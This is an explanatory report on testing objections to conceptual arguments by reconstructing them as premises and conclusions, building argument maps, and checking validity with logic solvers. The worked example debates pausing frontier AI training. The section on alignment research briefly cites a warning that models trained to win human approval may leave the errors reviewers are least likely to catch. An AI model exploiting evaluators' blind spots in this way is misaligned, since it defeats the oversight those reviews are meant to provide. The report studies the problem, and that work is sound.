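# Breaking conceptual arguments into checkable parts to test objections raised by AI

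## What an objection to a conceptual argument is and what there is to check

Many questions can't be settled by experiment or proof, such as whether an act is wrong, what would make a machine conscious, or whether a plan for controlling future AI systems is good enough. People make progress on them mostly by putting forward arguments and objecting to each other's. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write as many objections as anyone requests, but nobody has an answer key for telling the good ones from the bad. One response is to break the argument and the objection into smaller claims, check the logic and facts where possible, and identify what still needs judgment.

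In this report, the *position* is the argument or claim under attack. An *objection*, which much of the literature calls a critique, is a reasoned attack on a position. *Subclaims* are the smaller claims that make up a position or an objection.

### Conceptual questions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as conceptual, roughly, if people can't realistically look up or measure the answer and have no widely accepted method for finding it, but can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. The standard examples are questions about ethics, free will and consciousness.

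Nobody can describe a study or proof that would show whether utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, is the best moral theory. This is what makes the question conceptual, since difficulty alone would not. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, has remained unsolved for well over a century, but mathematicians have always agreed that a proof or a counterexample would settle it. Finding out whether a chemical causes cancer may take years and a lot of money, but toxicologists know what sort of study they would need.

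Many subjects mix the two sorts of question. In voting theory, whether a given list of axioms is consistent is a matter for proof, while which properties a voting rule *should* have is a conceptual question. This mixture makes it worth breaking arguments into parts, because people may be able to settle some parts of a debate even when they can't settle the whole.

AI developers have a practical interest in this because a model that could find flaws in safety arguments would be a very useful critic. Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, includes work that Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls "conceptual" because experiments and formal methods cannot evaluate it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, hope that models will help with this work, but point out that models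 are typically worse at tasks without feedback from such methods. It is also hard to tell whether a flaw that a model reports is real. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, warn that human judgment is systematically flawed on some research tasks, and that if developers train models to win human approval on those tasks, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

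Models already overrate bad objections. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers took objections that a human expert had rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1 and had the model Qwen 3.6-27B rate them too. It gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 that models had written, and to 10% of the 42 that people had written. Fluent, confident prose may explain the difference. But the model-written objections had entered the collection partly because AI judges tended to misjudge them, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. (After training on expert ratings, the model gave none of these objections such a high score.)

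### Validity and soundness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) describes an argument as a structure in which premises support a conclusion. In "all tigers are mammals, and no mammals have scales, so no tigers have scales", the first two claims are the premises and the last is the conclusion.

An argument is *valid* if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a silly example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. An argument is *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true, as in "every prime above 2 is odd, and 7 is a prime above 2, so 7 is odd".

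The tiger argument, which the same encyclopedia entry presents as sound, is unsound because pangolins are mammals and have scales. It is still valid, since validity depends only on form, and its conclusion is still true, since tigers have no scales. The pangolin objection therefore refutes the argument but not its conclusion. This is common in conceptual debates, and when an objection is good, it is easy to forget that the conclusion may still be true.

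Most arguments outside mathematics do not aim at validity. Someone who has seen many swans, all white, has a reason to think that all swans are white. A single black swan in Australia refutes that conclusion without casting doubt on the earlier sightings. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses this case to explain what philosophers call defeasible reasoning, in which the premises support the conclusion but further information can cancel that support. A valid argument, at least in classical logic, stays valid whatever premises are added.

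### Three ways to attack an argument

Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, distinguishes attacks on a premise, on an inference and on a conclusion. His example is open to all three: Peter, a professor of economics, says that cutting taxes raises productivity; experts are usually right about their own field; so cutting taxes raises productivity.

An objector can deny a premise, for instance by showing that Peter never said it. This works only if the premise is false or the case against it is at least as strong as the case for it. The position must also depend on the premise. Cooper and colleagues imagine someone who argues that either X or Y would establish Z, and gives X and Y independent chances of 50% each, which makes Z 75% likely. Completely refuting X lowers the probability of Z to 50%, so an entirely correct objection removes a third of the support for Z.

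An objector can also accept every premise and deny that they support the conclusion, which Prakken calls undercutting. For example, suppose an argument relies on Peter's expert opinion about taxes, and someone objects that Peter has political ambitions and that people with such ambitions are often unreliable about taxes. Peter may still be right, but his opinion is now a weak reason to believe the conclusion. The objection holds only if Peter has political ambitions and such ambitions make experts less reliable about taxes. If both are true, nobody needs to weigh the objection against the original argument, because the rule behind the inference no longer applies to Peter.

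Undercutting applies only to defeasible steps. To object that a supposedly valid argument is invalid, the objector must describe a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. "All popes live at the Vatican, and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so he is a pope" fails because someone who is not a pope, such as a gardener, could live there too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massey argued that one can show an argument is valid by finding a valid form that it fits, but failing to find one does not show that it is invalid, because a better translation into logic might reveal one.

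Finally, the objector can argue directly against the conclusion, perhaps with evidence that productivity stayed flat in countries that cut taxes. This objection succeeds only if it is at least as strong as the original argument. Even then, it may not show that the conclusion is false. Pollock imagines someone in a windowless room who hears from one reliable person that it is raining and from another, equally reliable, that it is dry. The sensible response is to hold no belief about whether it is raining.

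If the original argument is valid, however, a case against its conclusion is also a case against its premises taken together, since nobody can rationally reject the conclusion and accept all the premises. But the objector has not shown which premise is false. Someone who accepts each premise and the logic but still rejects the conclusion has to say which of these they would give up.

### Five kinds of subclaim

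Objections contain very different kinds of claims, and it is important to distinguish them. One position in Cooper and colleagues' collection is a defense of approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. Part of the defense is that people can vote honestly without strategy. In the objection, a voter named Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C. Approving both A and B would express her views best, but if she is confident that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she should approve only A. So voters do have to think strategically, and the system penalizes those who are bad at it.

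The table sorts some claims that could appear in this dispute. The factual claim and the forecast are invented additions.

| Kind of subclaim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical or mathematical | If C cannot win, approving B as well as A never helps A | Proof or calculation |
| Textual | The position states that voters can be honest without voting strategically | Reading the position |
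| Factual | In past approval elections, most voters approved a single candidate | Ballot records |
| Forecast | If the country adopts approval voting, more candidates will stand within ten years | Waiting, and until then similar past cases |
| Evaluative or interpretive | A voting system should not penalize people who are bad at strategy | Further argument and judgment |

Objections often go wrong in their textual claims, even though these look trivial. Cooper and colleagues describe the position that an AI agent that remembers everything is *potentially* very dangerous, and an objection that gives an example of a harmless agent with an excellent memory. The example may be good, but it refutes the claim that such agents are always dangerous, which the position doesn't make.

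Factual claims and forecasts differ mainly in when the evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out that every prediction also assumes that nothing unknown will interfere. A forecast about a policy's effects may never be tested if no government adopts the policy. Still, people can learn something about a forecasting method by grading old forecasts and short-range ones. Carlsmith observes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that ethics never provides this kind of feedback.

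The evaluative and interpretive group covers questions about what matters and what words mean. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had the model Claude Opus 4.5 produce counterexamples to definitions of ordinary concepts. One counterexample depended on whether children's make-believe with no fixed rules is a game. Four of five human raters said it is not, but the model, used as a judge, classified it as a game and cited psychologists and ordinary usage. Facts about usage are relevant to the question, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give them.

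A single sentence can also combine several kinds of claim. "Approval voting has failed wherever anyone tried it" makes a claim about the historical record and relies on a standard for what counts as failure. A checker who confirms the record still has to check the standard.

### Are arguments easier to judge than conclusions?

Checking an objection is most useful when judging it is easier than answering the original question, and Cooper and colleagues think it usually is. They argue that on philosophical issues, evaluating arguments is less contentious and less subjective than evaluating conclusions. Evaluating arguments gets easier when they come with context, and sometimes easier still when a judge considers one aspect at a time, such as how central the disputed claim is. They add that judging arguments also helps people make progress on the conclusions.

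Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object with trolley problems, cases in which people's moral reactions seem to depend on more than an act's consequences. Or he could object that the theory has trouble with infinite amounts of good. Both objections are sensible if Alice has not dealt with them. The trolley problems challenge something more central to the theory, but they will always rely on intuition. The objection about infinity can be nearly impossible to dispute, but it becomes almost irrelevant if Alice says she is defending the theory only for finite cases. Someone can agree with all of this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

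A smaller case makes the point more sharply. Someone claims to derive an "ought" from purely descriptive premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That is wrong, because the premise only reports what Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. A better objection is that the second premise brings in the "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three expert raters gave the bad objection between 0 and 0.05 overall, and the good one between 0.95 and 1. (The model Claude Opus 4 gave the bad one 0.9.)

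Cooper and colleagues concede that it is hard to give a theoretical justification for why the thesis should hold in general. They observe instead that few big philosophical debates have ever ended, though both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two philosophers can agree that an argument is important and disagree completely about whether it works. Stronger evidence comes from several raters who discussed their scores and came to agree closely on the strength of one objection, even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. But the group was small, they talked for seven or eight hours, and Cooper and colleagues allow that other raters might have produced different results.

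Judging counterexamples can still be hard, and without that kind of discussion, raters may agree only modestly. Drucker and Mahowald had five raters judge whether 60 counterexamples succeeded. Pairwise agreement ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, compared with 60% for the model.

In some cases the advantage disappears. If a position depends on God's existence and the objection simply denies that God exists, rating the objection means taking a side on that question. Thought experiments cause a milder form of the problem. One objection in the collection raises the question of whether a person born without legs is any freer to walk than a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and four raters' scores for its strength ranged from 0.30 to 0.83.

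Clashes of intuition caused much less of the disagreement among Cooper and colleagues' raters than the subject matter might suggest. The raters had more trouble working out what the position and the objection meant. In one case, they disagreed about which of several claims in a blog post was its conclusion, and an attack on the post's opening axiom mattered much more for some of those claims than for others.

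## Rewriting an objection as premises and a conclusion

Writing an objection as a numbered list of premises followed by a conclusion can reduce misunderstandings about it. Philosophers call the result a *reconstruction*, and it gives a checker separate claims to work on. Brun and Betz, in *Analysing practical argumentation*, describe four basic operations: deleting whatever doesn't contribute to the argument, rewording unclear statements, putting premises and conclusion in a standard order, and adding missing parts. They expect the work to take more than one pass, because later steps often reveal mistakes in earlier ones.

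### A worked example

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. The position is that one country should pause frontier AI training (the training of the most capable new models) for two years so that safety research can catch up. An AI writes this objection:

> This proposal is well-meaning but naive. AI is a global race, and nobody else will pause if we do. Foreign developers will overtake our labs, and those developers are less careful than ours. A pause would therefore raise the risk of catastrophe.

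The checker should start by finding the claim that the objection attacks. The AI wrote only that a pause would raise the risk, and getting from there to "the country should not pause" takes a further premise about what matters. Brun and Betz point out that arguments about what to do generally need such a premise and that people often leave it out. The position also leaves it unstated. Written out in full, the position's argument is roughly as follows: a pause would let safety research catch up; this would make catastrophe less likely overall; lowering that risk is worth the drawbacks of pausing; so the country should pause. The objection contradicts the second premise, that a pause would make catastrophe less likely overall. It does not contradict the conclusion or the other premises, including the claim that safety research would catch up.

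The next step is to find the stated premises. Words like "because" and "therefore" help, but Brun and Betz warn against relying on them and recommend finding the conclusion first, then looking for whatever could support it. Here the conclusion is in the last sentence, and the sentence before it contains two premises, one about foreign developers overtaking and one about how careful those developers are.

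The checker can cut "well-meaning but naive" because it describes the people who propose the pause. The sentence about the race is mostly imagery, but it also gives a reason to expect foreign developers to overtake, which is that they won't pause too. The checker should keep that reason and drop the image of the starting line.

Then the checker has to define the key terms. "Overtake" could mean having the best model for a few months or staying ahead for decades. "Less careful" could describe foreign developers today or at the time when they take the lead. If a term changes its meaning between premises, the argument may look valid when it isn't. Brun and Betz ask only for enough precision to avoid a wrong verdict. In this example, "overtake" means having more capable models than the country's labs, "less careful" describes foreign developers at the time they overtake, and "more likely" means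 more likely than if the country had not paused.

### The missing premise

The hardest part is usually adding *implicit premises*, which the argument needs but the arguer does not state. Brun and Betz say such gaps are extremely common because people leave out what they expect others to understand. They suggest starting with the "logical minimum", a premise of the form "if the stated premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Adding this premise makes any argument valid, but it may be too narrow to express what the arguer relies on.

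Brun and Betz use an example from the economist John Harsanyi, who attacked the maximin principle, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone must choose between a dull job in New York and a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. A plane crash is worse than a dull job, so maximin requires choosing New York, which Harsanyi considers irrational. A premise about these two jobs alone would be enough to make the argument valid. Brun and Betz instead add the maximin principle itself, stated for any two options, because Harsanyi wants to test it.

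For the AI's objection, the missing premise has to connect the careless developers to the overall risk. This gives the following reconstruction:

- P1: If the country pauses, foreign developers will overtake its labs.
- P2: Those developers are less careful.
- P3: If less careful developers overtake, catastrophe becomes more likely overall, even counting the safety research gained.
- Conclusion: If the country pauses, catastrophe becomes more likely overall.

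The AI did not state P3 and wrote nothing about the safety research gained, though much of the argument depends on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe without a pause is 10%. During a pause, being overtaken by less careful foreign developers adds 3 percentage points, and the extra safety research removes 5. The pause then lowers the risk to 8%. If the research removes only 1 point, the risk rises to 12%. P1 and P2 are true in both cases, so they cannot establish the conclusion without a comparison between the added danger and the gain from research.

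Strictly speaking, the word "overall" already covers this, but spelling it out helps because a checker in a hurry may agree that careless developers are dangerous and think that P3 is settled. The purpose of the pause is the gain from safety research, so an objection that leaves out that gain does not yet address the position.

A more systematic way to find such gaps is to use *argumentation schemes*, which are common patterns of everyday argument, each with critical questions for testing it. *Argument Schemes and Argument Mining*, by the philosopher Douglas Walton, who did much of the work on schemes, lists more than two dozen and mentions a later compendium of 96. The AI's objection resembles an argument from consequences, in which someone opposes an action because it would have bad results. The critical questions for this scheme are how likely those results are, what evidence there is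 for them, and whether the action also has good results that should count. The last question exposes the missing clause in P3. However, a scheme only suggests where to look and doesn't show how large the good results would be.

### A second reconstruction

The AI's text also fits a different argument. Perhaps the research wouldn't help because the developers in the lead would ignore it. On this reading, P1, P2 and the conclusion stay the same, but two premises replace P3:

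- P3a: The foreign developers will not use the safety research gained during the pause.
- P3b: If less careful developers overtake and do not use that research, catastrophe becomes more likely overall.

This argument is also valid, but its premises need different checks. Checking P3 requires estimating how much the research would reduce the risk and weighing that against the danger of careless developers. P3b is easier to accept because it covers only developers who ignore the research, but the argument now also needs P3a, a forecast about what foreign developers will do. Evidence about whether they adopted earlier safety methods, and whether the country's labs plan to publish their results, would help the checker assess P3a.

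The choice can change the verdict. If foreign developers readily adopt published safety methods, P3a is probably false and the second version fails. The first version may still hold, because the research might help everyone a little without making up for the change in who leads. A checker who wrote down only the second version would dismiss the objection too early.

Brun and Betz accept that several reconstructions may remain plausible and that choosing between them takes judgment. When two versions fit the text about equally well but need different checks, checking both is safer. A checker may also decide that the AI left out the safety research by mistake, in which case the objection is weak and has no unstated premise to recover.

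### Drawing the argument map

An *argument map* is a diagram of which claims support or attack which others. In Brun and Betz's definition, one argument supports another if its conclusion is, or implies, a premise of the other. It attacks the other argument if its conclusion contradicts one of the premises. With the first reconstruction, the map of the pause debate looks like this:

- The country should pause frontier AI training for two years.
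  - Support: Lowering the risk of catastrophe is worth the cost of pausing.
  - Support: A pause would make catastrophe less likely overall.
    - Support: A pause would let safety research catch up.
    - Attack: A pause would make catastrophe more likely overall.
      - Joint support: P1, P2 and P3.
        - Support for P1: Foreign developers would not pause too.

P1, P2 and P3 are *linked* premises, meaning they support the conclusion only together, so if any of them is false, this argument for the conclusion fails. If the AI had added that a pause might push researchers into secret projects with no safety rules, that would be a separate reason to expect more risk, and it could still hold if P1 were false. After finding one false premise, a checker who confuses the two structures will either reject reasons that still stand or keep an argument that has failed.

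Many people would use a list of pros and cons instead. Brun and Betz criticize such lists with an example from a debating handbook. One entry against nuclear power is that people in the 1950s expected it to be too cheap to meter, but taxpayers still subsidize it. The list doesn't show whether this entry supports another entry about high costs, casts doubt on an argument that the world needs nuclear power, or attacks nuclear power directly. It also tempts readers to count the entries on each side.

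Reconstruction can expose a premise that nobody was discussing. The handbook's case for nuclear power is that fossil fuels will run out and alternative sources can't meet growing demand. When Brun and Betz write this out, they have to add that growing demand *must* be met. Someone could accept every claim about fossil fuels and alternative sources but reject this premise, for instance because they think people should use less energy.

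Brun and Betz also aim to make each argument valid by adding general premises, so an objection to an inference appears on the map as an attack on one of those premises. Someone who thinks the AI's conclusion doesn't follow from P1 and P2 can deny the added premise, P3. The finished map doesn't settle who is right, because a claim with many supporting arguments may still be false, and an attack may rest on a bad premise.

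### Charity and who gets the credit

The *principle of charity* is the advice to prefer an interpretation on which the argument makes sense. Brun and Betz use it to choose between readings that fit the text equally well. They give it more weight when premises are missing, but note that each added premise makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Govier, in *A New Approach to Charity*, defends a moderate version of the principle of charity, which says that readers should not attribute an implausible claim or a bad inference to someone unless the wording, the context or background knowledge gives them good reason to. When the president of a nuclear energy company says that buried waste is "safe", he probably means that the risk is small and acceptable, not that it is zero. But if someone writes to a newspaper that Calgary is an unfriendly city because the people at its zoo were unfriendly, the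 word "because" is good evidence that the writer is making that hasty argument.

Other philosophers want readers to make every argument as reasonable as they can. Govier objects that this hides carelessness in the argument. It also tends to make other people seem to agree with the reader, because the reader judges what counts as reasonable by their own standards.

An expert who checks an objection written by an AI may know the debate well enough to turn a vague paragraph into a good objection almost without noticing, and then give the AI a high score for it. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, call improving someone else's argument "iron manning", the opposite of attacking a straw man. They think it is sometimes useful, for example when a teacher shows a student how to sharpen a point, but it can be unfair to earlier critics. In one case, the politician Eric Cantor falsely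 denied in an interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him by pointing out that tax rates were much lower after Reagan's cuts. That claim was easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it, and substituting it made the interviewer look dishonest when she had been right.

The same thing could happen in the pause debate. One reviewer might complain that the AI ignored the benefits of safety research. Another might see "even counting the safety research gained" in P3, mistake the checker's words for the AI's, and decide that the complaint was careless.

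How much to improve an objection depends on what the checker wants to know. Someone deciding whether to support the pause needs the strongest objection available, whoever thought of it. Charmides, a character in Govier's *A Dialogic Exercise*, holds that the point of analyzing any argument is to find out whether its conclusion is true, so the analyst may add better reasons. But someone grading the AI, or training it on the grades, has to judge the objection as the AI wrote it.

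It seems fair to attribute P3 to the AI, since it concluded that a pause would raise the risk and that conclusion needs something like P3. But the AI gave no reason to believe P3, and a checker who thinks of one shouldn't credit it to the AI. Adding P3a is more generous, because the AI didn't address whether foreign developers would use the research. Asking the AI which version it meant may not help much, since it can easily write a better objection when asked. A simpler precaution is to keep the original text next to the reconstruction and mark every premise the checker added.

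### Language models that build argument graphs

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this work by having a language model take the steps one at a time. The model lists the parts of an argument, rewords them so that each makes sense alone, and picks out the main conclusion. Then it works backwards, looking for claims that support or attack the conclusion, then for claims that support or attack those. Finally, it proposes implicit premises and separates attacks on claims from attacks on inferences. The output is a graph, an argument map that programs can process.

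One of their examples is an argument that a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would drop out and the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. The model added the premises that the board would act to prevent failures and that the teacher has to follow the board's directives. Both help connect what the board wants to what the teacher will do, and a critic could dispute either.

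Pirozelli and colleagues tested the system on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It identified 92.5% of the conclusions correctly. In the arguments where enough of its claims matched the textbook's, it also identified about 81% of the links between claims correctly. Two annotators rated its implicit premises 2.86 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3. These results are good, but the texts averaged only 332 characters, about the length of the invented objection above, and the system could not handle arguments whose conclusion was implicit.

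It did much worse on longer student essays. It scored 33 out of 100 for marking the same stretches of text as human annotators, compared with 85 for an older specialized system. This measure is harsh, since a claim that starts one word too early counts as wrong. But even when the researchers gave it the human-marked claims, it scored only 23 for finding the links between them.

The graphs also varied considerably from run to run. The researchers suggest generating several and keeping the most coherent one. That may work for textbook arguments, but with a bad objection the most coherent graph could be the one in which the model repaired the most flaws.

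Someone also has to check the graphs, and developers often use another language model for this. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested this approach on 112 short texts with correct graphs drawn by people. They planted defects such as missing fields, links to nonexistent claims and circular support, then had the model Gemini 3.7 Flash review each graph three times. It caught between 93% and 100% of each kind of defect on all three tries. But it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for 6.2% of them its verdict changed between identical requests. Some of the false alarms occurred because it treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it.

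An ordinary program catches all of these defects in about a millisecond and gives the same answer every time, so Bąba and Chudziak recommend using one first and saving language models and people for questions of meaning. Because they planted only structural defects, their experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer would notice a premise that misstates the original text, which is the more serious error for an objection like the one about the pause.

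They also had the model label each argument with one of Walton's schemes. In 21% of the graphs, at least one label was not a Walton scheme. The instructions mentioned Walton's taxonomy but did not list the permitted names. Adding a list would probably prevent most of these errors, though the model could still choose the wrong scheme. Other systems use a logic solver, a program that tests whether conclusions follow from premises, to help build the reconstruction.

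### Whether maps improve judgment

A correct map is useful only if it helps people judge the argument. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name for people who work with large sets of documents. A language model extracts claims, evidence and the assumptions that connect them, and proposes changes to the map, but only the user can accept those changes.

In one demonstration, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds sixteen pieces of evidence for and four against. Twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice, and the large trial in patients found no added benefit. The count makes a strong case only if results in mice carry over to people, an assumption not stated in any of the papers. With that assumption on the map, the researcher can question it.

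Four professionals who saw the system in hour-long sessions recognized this way of reasoning, but they told Vink and colleagues that an item's role in an argument doesn't determine how much it should count. The lawyer among them gives a Supreme Court decision more weight than a lower court's, even if both support the same claim. A consultant worried about losing control of the process, because sorting through documents was also how the consultant came to understand them. Four guided sessions can't show whether people reach better verdicts with a map than without one.

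*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled study that compared how four language models, including GPT-4o, and a formula ranked the arguments in debates by strength. The formula scores each argument by what supports and attacks it. On short debates, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. It rose to 0.32 when the researchers told the models to reason step by step and list the links between arguments before ranking. But the models are now old, and the formula also relies on these links and gives every argument the same initial strength. Closer agreement with it therefore doesn't mean that the models had become better at recognizing good arguments.

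A direct test with people would give two groups the same arguments, some with planted flaws, and show maps to only one group. None of these projects ran such a test.

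## Testing by formal logic whether the conclusion follows

Once an argument is written as a list of premises and a conclusion, a checker can test whether the conclusion follows. The usual method is *formalization*, translating each line into a logical language with exact rules. A computer program can then run the test without any knowledge of AI policy or ethics, because validity depends only on the argument's form.

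### Deriving the objection's conclusion

The simplest such language is propositional logic, which uses letters for whole statements and symbols for words like "and", "not" and "if". The objection to the pause needs four letters:

- A: The country pauses.
- O: Foreign developers overtake its labs.
- L: Those developers are less careful.
- R: Catastrophe becomes more likely overall, even counting the safety research gained.

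With an arrow for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", P1 becomes A → O, P2 becomes L, P3 becomes (O ∧ L) → R, and the conclusion becomes A → R. To prove an "if" statement, one assumes the first half and tries to reach the second:

1. A → O (P1)
2. L (P2)
3. (O ∧ L) → R (P3)
4. A (assumed)
5. O (from 1 and 4)
6. O ∧ L (from 2 and 5)
7. R (from 3 and 6)
8. A → R (from 4 to 7, dropping the assumption)

The argument is therefore valid, and anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject P1, P2 or P3.

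A solver usually works from the other direction, adding the denial of the conclusion to the premises and searching for a way to make them all true. Here the denial is that the country pauses and the overall risk does not rise, so A is true and R is false. But P1 then makes O true, P2 makes L true, and P3 makes R true, which contradicts R being false. No combination works, so the argument is valid. Four letters allow only 16 combinations of true and false, which a person could check by hand. Solvers become useful when there are dozens of letters, or when the argument depends on words like "all" and "some".

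### Riskier in one respect or riskier overall

Suppose a checker had left out the clause about safety research and written P3 as "if less careful developers overtake, catastrophe becomes more likely". This version sounds almost too obvious to dispute, and the argument still reads smoothly.

"More likely" now has two meanings. People accept the premise because careless developers add a danger, but the conclusion contradicts the case for pausing only if it means that the total risk goes up. Let D stand for "being overtaken adds some danger", and keep R for the overall claim. The hurried version of P3 is then (O ∧ L) → D. The derivation runs as before until line 7, where it reaches D but cannot go on to R. A solver would return a counterexample in which A, O, L and D are true and R is false, as in the earlier numerical example where the pause lowers the total risk to 8%.

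If *d* is the risk that overtaking adds and *s* is the risk that the research removes, the hurried premises show that *d* is greater than zero. The conclusion requires *d* to be greater than *s*, but none of these premises is about *s*. The missing step is the comparison of *d* with *s*, which the original P3 made.

But the solver finds this gap only if the translator gives the two uses of "more likely" different letters. If the translator wrote R for both, the solver would return "valid", which would be correct for the formulas. The mistake would be in the translation, which the solver doesn't check.

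### A loop with a solver and a judge

Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, built a system that automates this process and tries to catch bad translations. They call it AAR, for automatic argument reconstruction, and they made it to take apart the objections that reviewers raise against papers submitted to an AI conference. It works in a loop:

1. A language model copies out the reviewer's conclusion and reasons word for word.
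2. The model rewrites them as premises and a conclusion, and translates these into first-order logic, which extends propositional logic with "all", "some" and the properties of things. It also writes a key to the symbols and a proof.
3. The model checks whether the proof is circular, with the conclusion already among the premises. It then writes a short program that has the solver Z3 test validity.
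4. If the proof is circular or the argument is invalid, the model gets this feedback and returns to step 2.
5. Otherwise, the model uses the key to translate the formulas back into English.
6. The model, now acting as a judge, compares this English version with the original objection. If the version isn't faithful, the judge's reasons go back to step 2.

The loop runs for at most ten rounds, and the average was about three. Translating the formulas back into English lets the judge see what they mean. For example, if the translation into logic changed "some" to "all", the new English sentence should contain "all".

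With the loop, the share of valid reconstructions rose from 89.5% to 100%, and human annotators' average rating for faithfulness rose from 2.91 to 4.47 out of 5. Faithfulness needs its own test because a valid argument can still misstate the objection. In one example, a reviewer remarked that a paper could have tried using a single prompt, and that it would be interesting to see how this affected cost and performance. Without the loop, the model produced a valid argument that the paper *should* have tried this, which is a stronger claim than the reviewer made. With the loop, the conclusion was only that the alternative would have been interesting to evaluate.

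### A version for arguments of any kind

AAR assumes that every argument is meant to be valid and contains no fallacies. Either assumption may be false for objections to conceptual arguments. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, therefore present a generalized version, GAAR. Its instructions explain how to reconstruct generalizations, analogies and inferences to the best explanation as well as deductions.

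GAAR also looks for fallacies before it starts. A formal fallacy is an invalid pattern of inference, as in "if it is snowing, it is cold; it is cold; so it is snowing". When GAAR detects one, it skips the validity test, because a valid version would misrepresent the argument. For example, it correctly leaves this argument from one text in the collection invalid: "if there were no moral absolutes, cultures would disagree widely about morality; they do disagree widely; so there are no moral absolutes".

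The judge assesses faithfulness by three criteria. *Accuracy* means that the premises and conclusion do not distort what the arguer meant, *completeness* means that no essential premise is missing, and *parsimony* means that no premise is unnecessary. The solver helps with parsimony by removing any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses.

In one example, someone argues that society allows contraception, that abortion also prevents the development of a potential human being, and that society should therefore allow abortion. GAAR's first attempt relied on a rule about all practices that prevent the development of a potential human being. The judge rejected this attempt because the rule was too general, since it would also cover celibacy, and because the conclusion described what society allows, as the key used one symbol for both "we allow" and "we should allow". The second attempt used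 two symbols and a premise about contraception and abortion only, and it passed.

The solver pruned the morning-after pill from the first attempt because the proof didn't need it. The second attempt also left it out, and the judge called the result complete. But the arguer had mentioned the pill to strengthen the analogy. Each relevant similarity does that, even when the proof can reach its conclusion without it. Pruning can therefore remove part of the case, so a checker should look at what it removed.

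Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with AAR and with models that received a single detailed prompt. The table's last column shows how often a judge found each method's reconstruction more faithful than GAAR's, excluding ties.

| Method | Valid reconstructions | Wins against GAAR on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompt only | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompt only, with extended reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
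| GPT-5.2, prompt only, with its highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR | 100% | (baseline) |

GAAR is clearly better than AAR at handling general arguments. Its advantage in faithfulness over plain prompting is small, and against GPT-5.2 it almost disappears. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the grades behind these percentages. It had also run GAAR and served as the judge inside its loop, so GAAR had already revised its answers to pass checks by the same model that later graded them. A human expert who checked a sample of the grades agreed with 89.5%, which is decent, but an error rate of about 10% matters when the margin is two or three points.

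The validity figures also rely on a model, since Claude translated every reconstruction into formulas for the solver. A human expert found 207 of 209 sampled translations correct. That accuracy is very high, but the sentences came from GAAR's own reconstructions, which are already tidy and often in "if … then" form. The expert also compared the formulas only with the reconstruction, so the check could not show whether the reconstruction matched what the arguer wrote.

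The researchers used GAAR to build Arguinas, a collection of 3,175 arguments and their reconstructions. The arguments come from debating handbooks, newspaper columns, websites and language models. They have about eight premises each, and on average the original text leaves about 41% of these unstated. Training on Arguinas improved small models' scores on most of seven tests of reasoning about arguments. On a test of legal arguments, for example, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 47 after training on only the test's own training data, and 59 after training on both that data and Arguinas.

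### Why any argument can pass

Unless GAAR detects a formal fallacy, it keeps revising the argument until the solver accepts it, so a validity score of 100% mostly shows that the revision loop works. When Ryu and colleagues switched off the feedback about faithfulness, validity stayed at 100%, but the reconstructions won only 25% of comparisons against those of the full system.

Any argument can be made valid by adding the "logical minimum" from the previous section, "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". GAAR uses premises of this kind for arguments that are not deductive. In the earlier example of the white swans, adding "if all these swans are white, then all swans are white" makes the argument valid. A black swan in Australia, which previously defeated the inference without contradicting any premise, now shows that the added premise is false. The addition moves the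 doubt from the inference to a premise without providing any new information about swans.

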